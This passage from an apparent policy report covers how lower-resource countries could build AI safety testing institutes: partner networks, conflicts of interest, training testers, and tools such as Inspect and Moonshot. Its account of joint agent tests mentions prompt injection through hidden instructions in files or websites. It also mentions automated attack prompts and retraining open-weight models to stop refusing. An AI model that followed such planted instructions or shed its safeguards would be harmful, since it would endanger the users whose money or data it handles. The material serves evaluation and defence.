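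It is unclear whether anyone outside the project teams was using these tools by late 2026. In October Shrivastava said that 13 projects were in place, the same total as a year earlier, which suggests the stress-testing call had not yet added any. He was counting projects rather than finished tools. The government does publish some results for the wider AI programme. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports 62 prototypes and 20 deployed systems.

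Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, was blunter at the time, saying that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark", though his own institute leads two of the 13 projects. His remark may be too harsh on the newer projects. IndiaAI announced the winners of the second call in October 2025, ten months after opening it, so a team with a one-year grant would only just have finished. The criticism is fairer to the original eight, which had been under way for nearly two years.

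### Singapore's university centre

In 2024, Singapore gave the role of safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre, an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University, rather than building a network. *India's AI Safety Institute* (Sahiba, 2024) describes this as repurposing the centre and notes the centre's emphasis on transparency about AI-generated content.

A poorer country with one good computing department could copy this design at low cost. The university already has offices, a payroll, a way to hire students and the legal right to sign contracts. The government would have to write a mandate, fund a few permanent posts and pay for use of the models. It would not need a new law or the seven new bodies in South Africa's draft. Supervision is also easier than in India, because one team in one building does the work, and an official who doubts a result can ask to see the test run again.

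Singapore could do this cheaply because it had already paid for a capable research centre. In a country without one, naming a department the safety institute would not make its staff any better at testing models. Universities also tend to promote people for publishing new findings, but someone has to rerun the same 500 questions every time a health chatbot is updated, and a lecturer who does so may have nothing to publish. The government could fund posts where people are promoted for the quality of their testing.

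A single campus may lack people who speak all the country's languages. Canada divides the work between two existing organisations. The Logic reports that Canada's AI safety institute, which is part of the federal innovation department, funds researchers through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, while the National Research Council works on government concerns such as cybersecurity. A lower-resource country could similarly leave open research to a university and give confidential tests to a government laboratory, with one or two officials deciding which questions go to each.

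### What companies bring and what they want

Companies have two things that universities usually lack: engineers who have deployed AI systems and dealt with the failures, and records of real use. A bank with a Marathi chatbot, for example, may have thousands of conversations in which customers complained or gave up. These would make much better test material than questions a researcher invents.

Developers also control early access to closed models, but a general promise of access may not secure it. At the Bletchley summit, eight major developers agreed to let the British institute check their products before launch. The Logic reports that the institute then had trouble getting access, and Research Professional News reports that by May 2024 British MPs were expressing "major concern" about this. An institute with less standing should ask for a written agreement that names the model, the dates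 and the people who will have access.

India's ownership rules prevent the local subsidiaries of foreign developers from becoming partners. This keeps companies such as Google and Microsoft from shaping the institute from within, but the companies whose models Indians use most also cannot contribute engineers or model access through a cell. They can still take part less formally. CeRAI's *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026*, the provisional programme for an event at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, lists speakers from Microsoft Research, the Indian company Infosys and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, on a panel about shared safety resources for poorer countries.

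Companies may want a lot in return. Kumar tells start-ups that partners gain credibility and can help shape the rules they will later have to follow. He means this as an attraction, but it also describes a conflict of interest. The rules are still undecided, and Vaishnaw said in October 2026 that industry would play a key role in regulation, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). A company might also want to sell its testing tool, recruit the students it meets, or advertise that it works with the national safety institute, which customers could mistake for official approval of its products.

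Companies can still be good partners. A company that hopes to sell AI to hospitals benefits if hospitals can trust AI, and it may spend less on one shared test than on a different test for each customer. Its interests start to diverge from the public's when a test could embarrass it or help a rival.

### When a company helps to test its own product

Suppose a start-up that sells a Hindi health chatbot partners with the institute and helps write the benchmark for Hindi health advice. Its engineers will think of the questions they have already worked on. They may know that their chatbot handles diabetes well and drug interactions badly, and write forty questions about diabetes and three about drug interactions. The chatbot then ranks first, and a ministry buys it. Nobody has falsified a result, and the engineers may believe the test is fair.

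Disclosure is the easiest protection against conflicts of interest. Before each assignment, a partner can declare its products, investors and main customers, and the institute can publish the declaration with the results. The hub can then avoid assigning a company to test its own product. It should also be wary of assigning a direct competitor, who would have a reason to exaggerate faults and might learn confidential details. IndiaAI's stress-testing call has detailed rules on shareholding, travel costs and foreign collaboration, but none on conflicts of interest.

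Keeping testers' funding separate from the companies they assess is harder for an institute with little money. A company can pay a standard fee to the institute, which then chooses and pays the testers, so that their income does not depend on pleasing the company. India's cost-sharing rule makes this difficult because a partner company pays at least half the cost of its own project. A university partner may also seek its half from corporate donors. The rule lets an institute support more projects on a small budget, but exempting evaluations of commercial products and funding them entirely with public money would be sensible.

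Testers also need a right to publish that is agreed before testing starts. A fair contract might give the company 30 days to correct factual errors and fix dangerous faults, but no veto. IndiaAI's terms are fairly generous. Researchers must acknowledge the funding and send in a copy of the paper, but they do not need permission to publish. However, they must first protect any intellectual property, which could delay unwelcome findings. The terms also do not say what happens if a company that worked on the project objects.

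The last protection is to use tests that the company has not seen. The company can help decide what a benchmark should cover and supply examples from real use, while the hub or another partner writes the final questions and keeps them private. If the chatbot does much better on the published examples than on the private questions, its developer has probably tuned it to the examples. Even a small institute can produce such a test, since two doctors and a Hindi-speaking tester could write a hundred private questions in a few weeks.

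A company can refuse these conditions, but a ministry that wants to buy its product can require an independent test in the contract. This gives even a weak institute some influence over local and foreign suppliers, although a large foreign developer might prefer to lose a small customer.

The Indian government also faces the conflict between promoting AI and judging it. The programme that funds the safety projects also supports 20 Indian foundation models, large general-purpose models on which others build applications. The centre in charge of developing such models has a budget nearly a hundred times the one for safety. Paying an outside university to test these models helps only if the university can publish its report without worrying about its next grant.

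### Scattered projects, short grants and a small hub

The 13 projects together do not yet provide a way of testing AI systems. Four concern bias and three concern deepfakes, both of which matter in India, but none is clearly devoted to severe risks from frontier models, even though the institute's mandate includes preparing the country for next-generation AI. The second call also covered tools for watermarking and stress testing, but none of the five winners was in either category. A programme of open calls depends on who applies and who writes the best proposal, so its projects can easily leave gaps.

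Maintenance is the more serious problem. A deepfake detector learns the traces that today's video generators leave, and each new generator may leave different ones. If the student who wrote the detector graduates and the grant ends, police could continue to rely on a tool that misses more and more fakes. One of the deepfake projects is partly protected because the forensic service of Himachal Pradesh, a state in northern India, is a partner. The service is likely to notice when the tool stops working, but it may not have the money to fix it.

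The hub would need its own testers to catch such failures, and it is unclear how many it has. Staff whom partners post to New Delhi could help, but they would often be checking their own employers' work. If each of the 13 existing projects received ₹1 crore, together they would have used almost two thirds of the five-year budget, so the hub could not hire many people without more money.

Supporters of the hub-and-spoke model can reasonably argue that it allows work to start sooner. India's AI specialists already work in universities and companies across the country, and a central laboratory would have to persuade them to move to Delhi on government pay. Through partners, 13 teams could start work before the institute formally existed. These teams would also probably survive a change of minister or a cut to the hub's budget better than a new office would. Sahiba also argues that the spokes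 should include start-ups, large companies, universities, civil society and government, because the harms of AI depend on language and culture. It would be hard to bring that range of expertise into a single laboratory.

Some scattering is also reasonable at first, since nobody knows which approach to detecting fake voices will work best. IndiaAI seems to have learned from its early calls for proposals. For the stress-testing project, it refuses to fund academic concept notes and benchmarks that cannot be reused, and it requires every proposal to cover at least two of four areas, which include security and fairness.

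But this defence applies much better to the spokes than to the hub. Sahiba herself wants the institute to have ample funding and leading researchers of its own, which ₹20.46 crore can hardly pay for. Without staff at the hub who can rerun a partner's test and reject a bad one, India has a research grant programme but still nobody a ministry can ask whether a chatbot is safe.

A country with less money than India could start with two or three partners and fewer, longer projects. It could reserve perhaps a fifth of each grant for maintenance in the second and third years, and require each team to name, before it starts, the public body that will use the tool. The hub could then be as small as two or three experienced testers, provided they spend most of their time testing the partners' tools rather than processing paperwork.

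## Training specialists and keeping them

Very few people in lower-resource countries have tested AI systems for a living, so an institute there has to train most of its own staff. Trained staff are attractive to employers abroad who pay far more. How many testers a country has therefore depends as much on how long they stay as on how many it trains.

### The jobs to fill

*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) defines safety capacity to include skilled researchers, evidence on local harms, evaluation methods and red-teaming. This work amounts to about five jobs in a small institute.

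| Job | Main work | Likely recruit | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineer | Writes, runs and logs the tests | Programmer | Several months of supervised testing on real models |
| Statistician | Decides how many questions a test needs and whether a difference is real | Analyst from the national statistics office | A short course on how models' answers vary from run to run |
| Linguist and annotator lead | Writes questions in local languages and manages the native speakers who score the answers | University linguist, translator or teacher | Practice in writing scoring rules and checking that scorers agree |
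| Security specialist | Leads red-teaming and protects confidential test data | Penetration tester from a bank | Attacks that work on language models |
| Policy adviser | Agrees with a ministry what a test is for and explains the result | Civil servant or lawyer | Enough hands-on testing to recognise a weak result |

Suppose a Kenyan health ministry wants to choose between two chatbots that answer patients in Dholuo. The adviser finds out which mistakes would disqualify a chatbot. The linguist writes the questions with nurses who speak the language, the engineer runs them, and the security specialist tries to trick both chatbots into giving dangerous advice. If one scores 82 out of 100 and the other 76, the statistician has to warn the ministry that the gap may be due to chance.

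The linguist may be the hardest of the five to find, because good tests in neglected languages need more than a translator. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), researchers have to work on these tests with native speakers and partners such as teachers and language activists. Some suitable people are already in training. AI4D (2026) describes scholarships for women in seven African countries, some of whom are working on speech recognition for languages such as Dholuo.

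An institute with three posts would have to combine jobs. It would need its own engineer and linguist, since they do most of the daily work, but it could borrow a statistician for a day a week and teach the engineer some security.

### From student to staff member

A future tester usually starts with a course and then does a project supervised by someone experienced. A fellowship pays for several months of full-time or part-time research. After that, a secondment to a larger institute would show the trainee how a professional team works, and a permanent post at home would put the training to use.

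Universities are the obvious place to start training specialists, but *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) points out that many universities in poorer countries lack advanced computing, up-to-date curricula and specialist lecturers. The University of Cape Town is trying to fill the gap with an AI safety hub funded by Canadian and British public bodies. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists a planned honours course in AI safety, red-teaming workshops and research places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. That is a small number for a continent, but the graduates could staff several small institutes if they chose to work there.

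Outside the universities, AI Safety South Africa has run two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each. *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal for donations on the website Manifund, credits the organisation's director with helping at least ten people move into AI safety. Its examples are a software engineer at BlueDot Impact (which runs AI safety courses), a fellow on another research programme and people who have written several papers, but no testers at public institutes.

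A camp for 24 people in South Africa in November 2024 shows most clearly how the pool of candidates narrows after training. Its organisers reported on Manifund that eight participants went on to apply for entry-level positions such as fellowships. All eight passed the first screening, but only two reached the later stages. Two participants worked on evaluations for the British institute through a group in Cape Town.

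The organisers also asked participants what might keep them out of the field. During the camp, the number who worried that they did not know enough fell from 15 to 8, while the number who worried about funding rose from 5 to 10. Participants had apparently learned a good deal about AI safety, including that few people fund it. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that more introductory courses would mainly leave more people waiting for the next step.

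More than 1,000 people applied for the ten places on a three-month fellowship that AI Safety South Africa ran in Cape Town in early 2026. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* lists the fellows' eight countries. Only two of them, South Africa and Sudan, are in Africa, so Africans can have taken at most four of the places. The organisers wanted an international group, and local researchers gain from the contacts. But a government that funded such a programme to staff its own institute would want to reserve most of the places for local researchers.

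The fellows worked on how AI agents cooperate, which is quite different from testing a ministry's chatbot. But one of them built a framework for testing whether agents can judge when to share private information, and someone who can do that could probably learn to write a benchmark for a clinic fairly quickly.

The ILINA Program, founded by Cecil Abungu, is aimed at Africans. In 2024 it offered a 12-week seminar in Nairobi or online, followed by about three months of part-time mentored research that paid fellows $3,500. The 2026 round has separate governance and technical tracks and pays $5,000, according to the listing *Junior Research Fellowship*. The technical track requires Python and quantitative skills, so an ordinary computing graduate can apply. ILINA Program (2024) lists fellowships its alumni later joined, including one at GovAI, a British research centre, but does not give the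 number who joined each.

Secondments seem to be the weakest part of training. At an event recorded in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called for talent-sharing schemes between countries, with Southeast Asia in mind. India plans to do something similar domestically by posting staff from partner organisations to New Delhi. For a new institute, six months in London or Singapore could be more useful than another course, provided that the trainee has a post to come back to and so is less likely to take a job abroad.

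### Mass courses and what they teach

Governments and companies have put much more effort into teaching large numbers of people to use AI than into training specialists. Kenya's AI National Skilling Initiative has trained over 600,000 people, according to Digital Watch's *Kenya leads the way in AI skilling across Africa*. Microsoft announced the initiative in 2024 with a target of training one million people in AI and cybersecurity. Microsoft also reports that a sister programme in Nigeria has "reached" more than 350,000 people, though not all of them may have been trained.

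These totals do not show how long people studied or whether they passed a test. Khusoko's *Africa's AI jobs boom needs unified skilling strategy* (2025) describes a Kenyan campaign that gave more than 1,300 gig and platform workers career advice and AI training. This may well help freelancers find work, but it does not prepare them to test AI models.

Training for Kenya's public servants is closer to an institute's needs, though the planned numbers are much larger than the number known to have been trained. TechArena (2024) reported a target of 300,000 public servants in three years, including 50,000 in the first. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya unveils AI skilling project for 100,000 public servants* gives a target of 100,000. Digital Watch reports that "thousands" have been trained so far.

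Mass courses can still help a safety institute. A clerk who knows that chatbots invent facts is more likely to report a fault, and some of the people who take a basic course will have a talent for finding faults. Even one in 10,000 of Kenya's 600,000 would be 60 people, several times what a small institute needs. The organisers could find them cheaply by ending each course with an optional exercise in breaking a chatbot and inviting the best participants to a longer course.

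A programme for African lecturers lies somewhere between the mass courses and the small fellowships. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, is paying $1.1 million for it, and the FATE Foundation in Nigeria is running it with the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences. It covers Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. It aims to train more than 30,000 students in advanced AI and make the course part of ordinary degrees, so that universities keep teaching it after the grant ends (allAfrica, *Nigeria*, 2026). Lecturers from five South African universities joined in November (Whitehead, *Google-Backed AI Research Programme Reaches South African Universities*, 2026).

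If the lecturers' programme reaches its target, it will have cost about $37 a student, which pays for a share of a class. Each place on the Cape Town fellowship cost around $20,500 and included a stipend, housing and close supervision. Neither account of the lecturers' programme mentions safety testing, and the speakers at the Nigerian launch talked about using AI to solve national problems. But a lecturer who already teaches students to build a model could add a few weeks on testing one, so the programme may be the cheapest way in the region to train large numbers of junior testers.

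South Africa and China are also planning an AI talent centre. *South Africa and China Plan AI Talent Centre* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that preparatory work is under way and that the aims are to build skills and the capacity to innovate and to work more closely with Chinese institutions. These aims do not include safety testing, although China has people who could teach it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a set of safety tests from a Beijing institute and a framework for managing frontier risks that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory helped to write. South African negotiators could ask for a course in safety testing while the plans are still open.

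Kenya's declaration with Anthropic covers both skills and safety, according to Nyambura's *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills*. Kenya could ask the company to train testers as well as users, but it would then need someone else to teach them to test Anthropic's own models.

### What the International AI Safety Report found

Sceptics of such programmes can point to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which described an "AI R&D divide", a gap between regions in AI research and development. In 2023, developers in the United States made 56% of the world's notable general-purpose models. The report attributed the divide mainly to the cost of computing power. Top chips cost $20,000 to $30,000 each, and developers typically trained a leading model on thousands or tens of thousands of them. The report also cited the concentration of skilled people in the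 United States and China.

They concluded that attempts to close the divide had not succeeded. Technology companies were spending more on AI training in Africa, Latin America and Asia, but there was "no evidence that such training improves the production of significant AI models". New data centres drew nearly as much doubt, because they might go unused in a country with too few experts.

The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), does not update this finding. It narrows its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops the section on the divide. The 2025 conclusion is therefore the latest in the series, and the omission is not evidence that the view has changed.

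The finding is also weaker than it may sound. The 2025 paper found little evidence about the results of training, so it does not show that training fails. It measured success by the number of significant models a country produces, which no course could raise much in a country that cannot afford thousands of chips.

An institute that trains testers has a different aim, since people can test a model without having the resources to build one. A fair measure of a testing course would be how many graduates can find faults that a second team confirms, and how many still do this work two or three years later. None of the programmes above has published such figures.

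There is some direct evidence that a team in a lower-resource country can do this work to an outside standard. A team of four from AI Safety South Africa completed four paid tasks for the British institute, which later gave the organisation a grant of $134,000 for research on evaluation methods. The organisation's *Community Update* describes some of its work for the institute as tests of what AI systems can do autonomously. But the team is based in Cape Town, which has one of Africa's leading universities, so a team in Mbabane might need much longer to reach that standard.

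### How losses limit the size of an institute

Suppose an institute hires *h* people a year and loses a share *q* of its staff each year. Its staff grows until the number who leave each year equals the number who join, which happens at *h/q* people. With six hires a year and losses of 30%, the institute settles at 20 people. If it halves its losses to 15%, it settles at 40 without training more people each year.

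The benefit of keeping people takes time to appear. Starting from nothing, the institute with 30% losses would have about 17 people after five rounds of hiring, and the one with 15% losses about 22. After ten rounds they would have about 19 and 32. A minister who wants results before the next election will therefore gain more from extra hiring, even if keeping people is the better investment.

Few lower-resource countries could pay 40 testers. An institute with money for only 20 posts would need three new people a year instead of six if it cut annual staff losses from 30% to 15%. Its staff would also be more experienced, with about 12 of the 20 having been there for at least three years, compared with 7 at the higher rate.

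The Cape Town fellowship gives a rough idea of what an institute could afford to spend on keeping staff. If training each recruit costs $20,500, needing three fewer recruits a year saves $61,500, or about $3,000 for each of the 20 staff, the same as one month's stipend on the fellowship. The true saving is probably larger, since senior staff also spend time teaching newcomers, but it would not pay for salaries close to those abroad.

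The 30% is only an assumption, and losses among public-sector AI testers in poorer countries are largely unknown. The evidence on AI specialists in general is worrying. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 describes the United States as their top destination and found that Britain, China and countries across Europe were rapidly increasing recruitment, in some cases through special immigration routes. But emigration does not always shrink a country's pool of talent. India's concentration of skilled AI workers has risen by 263% since 2016, according to the same report, probably helped by its large software industry.

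Some training openly prepares people for jobs abroad. AI Safety Hub Nigeria, founded in 2025, offers a free four-week course with individual coaching on applications to international fellowships, and it aims in part to prepare Africans for "global AI safety careers". This is good for the students, and some may return with experience they could not have got at home. But a government that relied on such courses for its staff would be paying to train people for other countries' institutes.

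Good local employers give people who leave an institute a reason to stay in the country. Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft's Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations*, reports that Microsoft told employees at the centre in October 2026 that it was closing the engineering operations there. A Kenyan institute with vacancies could have hired some excellent engineers that month. But the closure also leaves fewer such jobs in Nairobi, so engineers who later leave public posts are more likely to go abroad.

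### Ways to keep people

Better pay is the most direct remedy, and low pay already limits who can take part. The Cape Town fellowship paid $3,000 a month plus housing, according to *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. ILINA pays $5,000 for a seminar followed by four months of project work at 20 hours or more a week, which a graduate with a family to support may have to refuse. According to Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, ILINA has asked donors for enough to pay each fellow $12,000, in line with other fellowships in the field.

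A public institute cannot outbid foreign AI companies, but it can try to match what a local bank pays a good programmer. Since it can't do that for everyone, it makes sense to exempt two or three posts from the civil service pay scale, starting with the evaluation engineer. Other civil servants may resent this, so the mandate should include the exemption rather than leave it to a sympathetic minister.

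An institute could also use a return bond, a contract requiring anyone who trains abroad at public expense to come back and work for a set time or repay the cost. A bond costs the institute little and makes an expensive secondment easier to defend. But a court in Lusaka will struggle to collect from someone in California, and a rich employer can pay off the debt. A long bond may also put off the best candidates, who have other offers. A fair bond might require a year or two of work after a six-month secondment, with the debt shrinking every month, and lapse if the institute has no post for the person on return.

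Joint university posts look more promising because they could improve both *q* and *h*. A lecturer who spends half the week at the institute has two sources of income and more job security, so *q* may fall. She also teaches students who could become the next recruits, so *h* may rise. The AI4D scholarships already support early-career academics who supervise master's students, and some of them would be natural candidates for these posts. However, each employer may expect more than half of her time. A written agreement on teaching hours can limit this problem but probably not prevent it.

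Remote work lets a specialist earn foreign money without emigrating, as with AI Safety South Africa's contracts with the British institute. A small institute could take on similar paid work for part of the year to supplement salaries. It could also hire emigrants for a few hours a week to check test designs. But a tester in Nairobi who works full-time for a company in San Francisco is almost as unavailable to the Kenyan institute as if she had moved, although she still pays taxes in Kenya and may teach an evening class.

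Interesting work is the cheapest incentive to offer, and it seems to have attracted recruits to the British institute. But they gave up much higher pay for salaries that were still comfortable, which is easier than taking a public job that won't cover school fees. A small institute can offer problems that nobody else is working on, publication under the tester's own name and a place in joint tests with other countries. It also has plenty of repetitive work. Sharing this among all the staff, and giving everyone a day a week for their own research, would probably keep some people longer than a small pay rise would.

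## Transferring testing tools, know-how and model access

Trained testers need software to run tests, practical knowledge of how tests go wrong, models to examine and computers. A lower-resource country may have to get all four from abroad, on different terms. Anyone can copy software and test data at almost no cost, whereas AI chips are physical goods that a few companies make and governments can withhold, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Practical knowledge mostly moves with the people who have it. Access to an unreleased model depends on its developer.

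How much a country gains from any of these also depends on its absorptive capacity, meaning its ability to recognise and use outside knowledge. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave the term its standard meaning in a 1990 paper about companies, which argued that a company's own research produces new findings and also keeps its staff able to understand other people's. A company that neglects a field for too long may no longer recognise which outside ideas are valuable. Having one well-informed employee is also not enough if the knowledge never reaches colleagues who could use it. A small safety institute therefore has a reason to run some tests itself, even when a larger institute has already published the results.

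### What Inspect and Moonshot do

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source toolkit, came out in May 2024. It gives users more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to the institute's *inspect-ai*.

A test in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* has three parts, which the documentation calls datasets, solvers and scorers. A dataset is usually a table with questions in one column and the right answers, or marking instructions, in another. A solver gets an answer from the model. The simplest solver sends the question and collects the reply, while others make the model reason first or give it tools. A scorer marks the reply by matching text or by asking a second model, known as a model judge, to grade it. Inspect also keeps a log that testers can read afterwards.

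Suppose a nurse in Kisumu writes fifty questions in Dholuo about sick children, with a note on what a safe answer must include. A programmer with a testing toolkit can put them in a table and run them on several companies' models by changing the model's name in one command. Without the toolkit, the programmer would have to write separate code for each company's service, and more code to store and mark the replies.

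Moonshot, from the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore, also runs benchmarks, and its automated "attack modules" generate hostile prompts for red-teaming. It comes with tests of Tamil and of medical knowledge, among others, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot*. Moonshot can run in a web browser, so a linguist who cannot program could probably do more of the work than with Inspect. It is open source too, though the foundation describes it as still in beta.

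### What remains after the download

The institute has to pay to use commercial models and needs an account with each developer. If a ministry's chatbot runs on the ministry's own server, somebody also has to write a connector between the chatbot and the toolkit.

A modest computer can run most of the tests in Inspect's companion library. The library's guide, Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* (2026), recommends about 100 gigabytes of free disk space. Most tests need only half a gigabyte of free memory, although a few need up to 32. Users can also copy the test data to a computer without an internet connection, which may help in offices with unreliable internet, but they would still need a connection to question a model on a developer's servers.

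AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, are harder to test safely. An agent may write and run its own code, so testers have to isolate it from their other systems. The AI Security Institute provides three add-ons for this and a written protocol for choosing among them, because tools "can be unhelpful without providing guidance on when to use them".

The UK AI Security Institute published much more of this guidance in June 2026. Its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* divides the work of evaluation into five layers, and Inspect mainly covers the first, which is writing and running tests. The others are isolating dangerous tests, managing calls to developers' services, giving researchers a place to work, and hosting the largest open-weight models on supercomputers. A five-person institute could skip the last layer and track its calls to models in a spreadsheet.

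The playbook describes what the British institute learned in two years of building this system. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, gave up its own software after trying Inspect for three months, and said that some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build. An institute with one programmer could benefit more, because it might never have built those features itself, but only if that programmer can keep the system running.

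Much of the playbook is about testing frontier models at scale. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, is written more directly for organisations that use AI in ordinary services. It draws on tests by more than 30 companies. A health ministry with a new chatbot would probably find the kit a better starting point than the playbook.

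### The pilot test of November 2024

The International Network's first joint test shows why transferring the ability to test models takes more than good software and a manual. American, British and Singaporean testers put the same questions to the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, and at first got noticeably different scores. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains how they traced the differences. The three teams worked from October to November 2024, met every week, and used both of the testing tools Inspect and Moonshot.

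One test consisted of school mathematics problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight. The Singaporeans' first score was 89.9 per cent, compared with 94.8 for the British and 96.4 for the Americans. The British and American margins of error were about half a point, so chance was unlikely to explain the differences.

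The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that their programs picked out the final answer differently and allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning. For example, a program that looks only for "1250" will mark a correct answer of "1,250 shillings" wrong, and a program that cuts the model off too early will have no final answer to mark. After corrections, the Singaporean score rose to 96.2.

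A team working alone could easily have published 89.9 per cent, because the figure looks plausible. A manual can tell testers to check how their program reads answers, but they are much more likely to find the error when two other teams have run the same test and got a different result.

The second test checked whether the model would invent answers to questions that a text did not answer. Here the teams chose different instructions on purpose:

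| Team | Worked examples | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | None | Basic | 73.3 |

All of these scores are valid. The American score is closer to the best the model can do, which matters when testing for dangerous abilities, while the British one may be closer to what an ordinary user would get. The Network's members discussed reporting a range of scores across different instructions and agreeing on methods in writing before a test begins.

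Only the Americans ran the third test, which covered 14 languages. The model did far better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. But the worked examples were in English for every language, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage. The members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

### The joint exercise on AI agents

After a second exercise on testing models in different languages, the Network turned to AI agents in 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyber-attacks.

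The fraud and leakage tests used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent but a file or website contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group required care. For example, an agent asked to post a list of tweets might find a password in one of them. Agents passed if they refused the harmful requests and completed the innocent ones safely.

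The agents did badly. In Kiswahili, a larger closed model passed about 51 per cent of the tasks and a smaller open-weight model about 20 per cent. Some failures were technical, such as an agent not finding a file, so the agents did not necessarily cause harm in every task they failed. Each model was run only once per language, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

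Model judges did not remove the need for human marking. In Kiswahili, their marks differed from those of human annotators in about 40 per cent of cases, one of the highest rates for any language. A small institute that relied on a model judge to save money could therefore end up with hundreds of unreliable marks.

The participants learned that translation can introduce errors into a test. A translator might change a person's name in the task but not in the code for the agent's tools. The agent then cannot find the person, and testers may mistake the translation error for a fault in the model. The teams also had to agree on what counted as safe. Kenyan and French annotators, for example, might reasonably disagree about whether it is acceptable to send a patient's personal details to a doctor without making them anonymous.

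The cyber strand suggests that institutes could save money by running fewer and shorter attempts. Testers gave agents ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models process, per attempt. But tokens beyond the first million made little difference, and uncertainty about the success rate stopped falling after about five attempts. Five attempts of one million tokens would have cut the maximum token budget for each task by four fifths. These limits may be too low for today's stronger agents, which can make better use of a long attempt, so an institute should first try a few tasks at different limits.

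The two published accounts of the exercise also disagree about which model did worse at high temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. Seah and colleagues found that "Model E" did worse and "Model F" was largely unaffected. The UK AI Security Institute's shorter account, *International joint testing exercise*, reverses the two. Seah and colleagues are probably right, because two separate analyses in their full report agree. A participant could check the logs to settle this, but an institute that had read only the shorter account might not notice the discrepancy.

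### Kenya's part

Kenya's team wrote ten of the roughly 80 fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation, and built the tools for them. It also translated the tasks into Kiswahili, marked the agents' behaviour and helped analyse the cyber tests. The reports call the team "Kenya AISI", though an office or a small group of experts could take part under that name without being a dedicated institute.

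Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests on Moonshot and sent the results to the other teams for marking. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no documented case of Kenya running a model in any of the Network's three joint tests. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, Africans often supplied languages, data and ideas for tests, while outside organisations controlled the computing power, funding or access to models. Projects that designed their own tests but did not control these resources were at most partly independent.

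Adan and colleagues classify Kenya's role as "extractive collaboration", which seems a little harsh. Kenya marked answers in the second exercise but designed tasks in the third, and its staff are named authors of the report. The report on the agent exercise does not describe Canada or Japan as running models either, and both are rich countries. Large projects have to divide the work. As Adan and colleagues acknowledge, this division does not show whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone.

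Kenya could find out fairly cheaply whether it has acquired the ability to run this kind of test. Its team could run the Kiswahili tasks in Nairobi on the same open-weight model, mark the results and compare them with Singapore's. If the scores were close, or the team could explain why they differed, Kenya would have that ability. If the team got stuck, it would at least know whether to ask for programming help, money or computing power.

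### Levels of access to models

Running a test also requires enough access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish "black-box" access, which lets testers ask questions and read the replies, from "white-box" access, which also lets them examine and retrain the model. "Grey-box" access lies in between. For a small institute, there are four practical options:

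| Access | What it is good for | Main obstacle | Position of lower-resource institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Testing the product people use | Cost and limits on use | Available to those that can pay |
| API with safeguards off | Finding out what the model could do if it did not refuse | Developer's permission | Unclear whether any has had it |
| Access before release | Finding faults before the public does | Developer's permission and little time | None received Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 |
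| Open weights | Studying and changing the model itself | Computing power and skilled staff | Available to those with enough computing power |

Testing a model through public access can be unreliable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists problems such as strict limits on the number of questions, updates in the middle of a test, and companies substituting a weaker model without notice when their servers are busy. An institute should record the exact model version and the date, and repeat some early questions at the end to see whether the answers have changed.

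Which version of a model testers need depends on what they are testing. If a model refuses to help design a computer virus, a tester cannot tell whether it could have helped. Developers can provide a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse, which shows what a criminal might obtain by getting around the safeguards. But a tester checking whether the model still refuses harmful requests in siSwati needs the ordinary version with its safeguards on.

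Early access is useful only to an institute that is ready to use it. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose a Kenyan team wanted to run the 156 Kiswahili agent tasks twice on a new model. Marking the results at ten minutes each would take one person 52 hours. The team would need its translations, software and several trained annotators ready before the developer gave it access.

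Open-weight models give testers the deepest access without anyone's permission. A tester can examine what happens inside the model, train it further so that it stops refusing requests, and keep the same version for years. But findings about an open-weight model may not apply to the closed model that a ministry uses.

### Equipment

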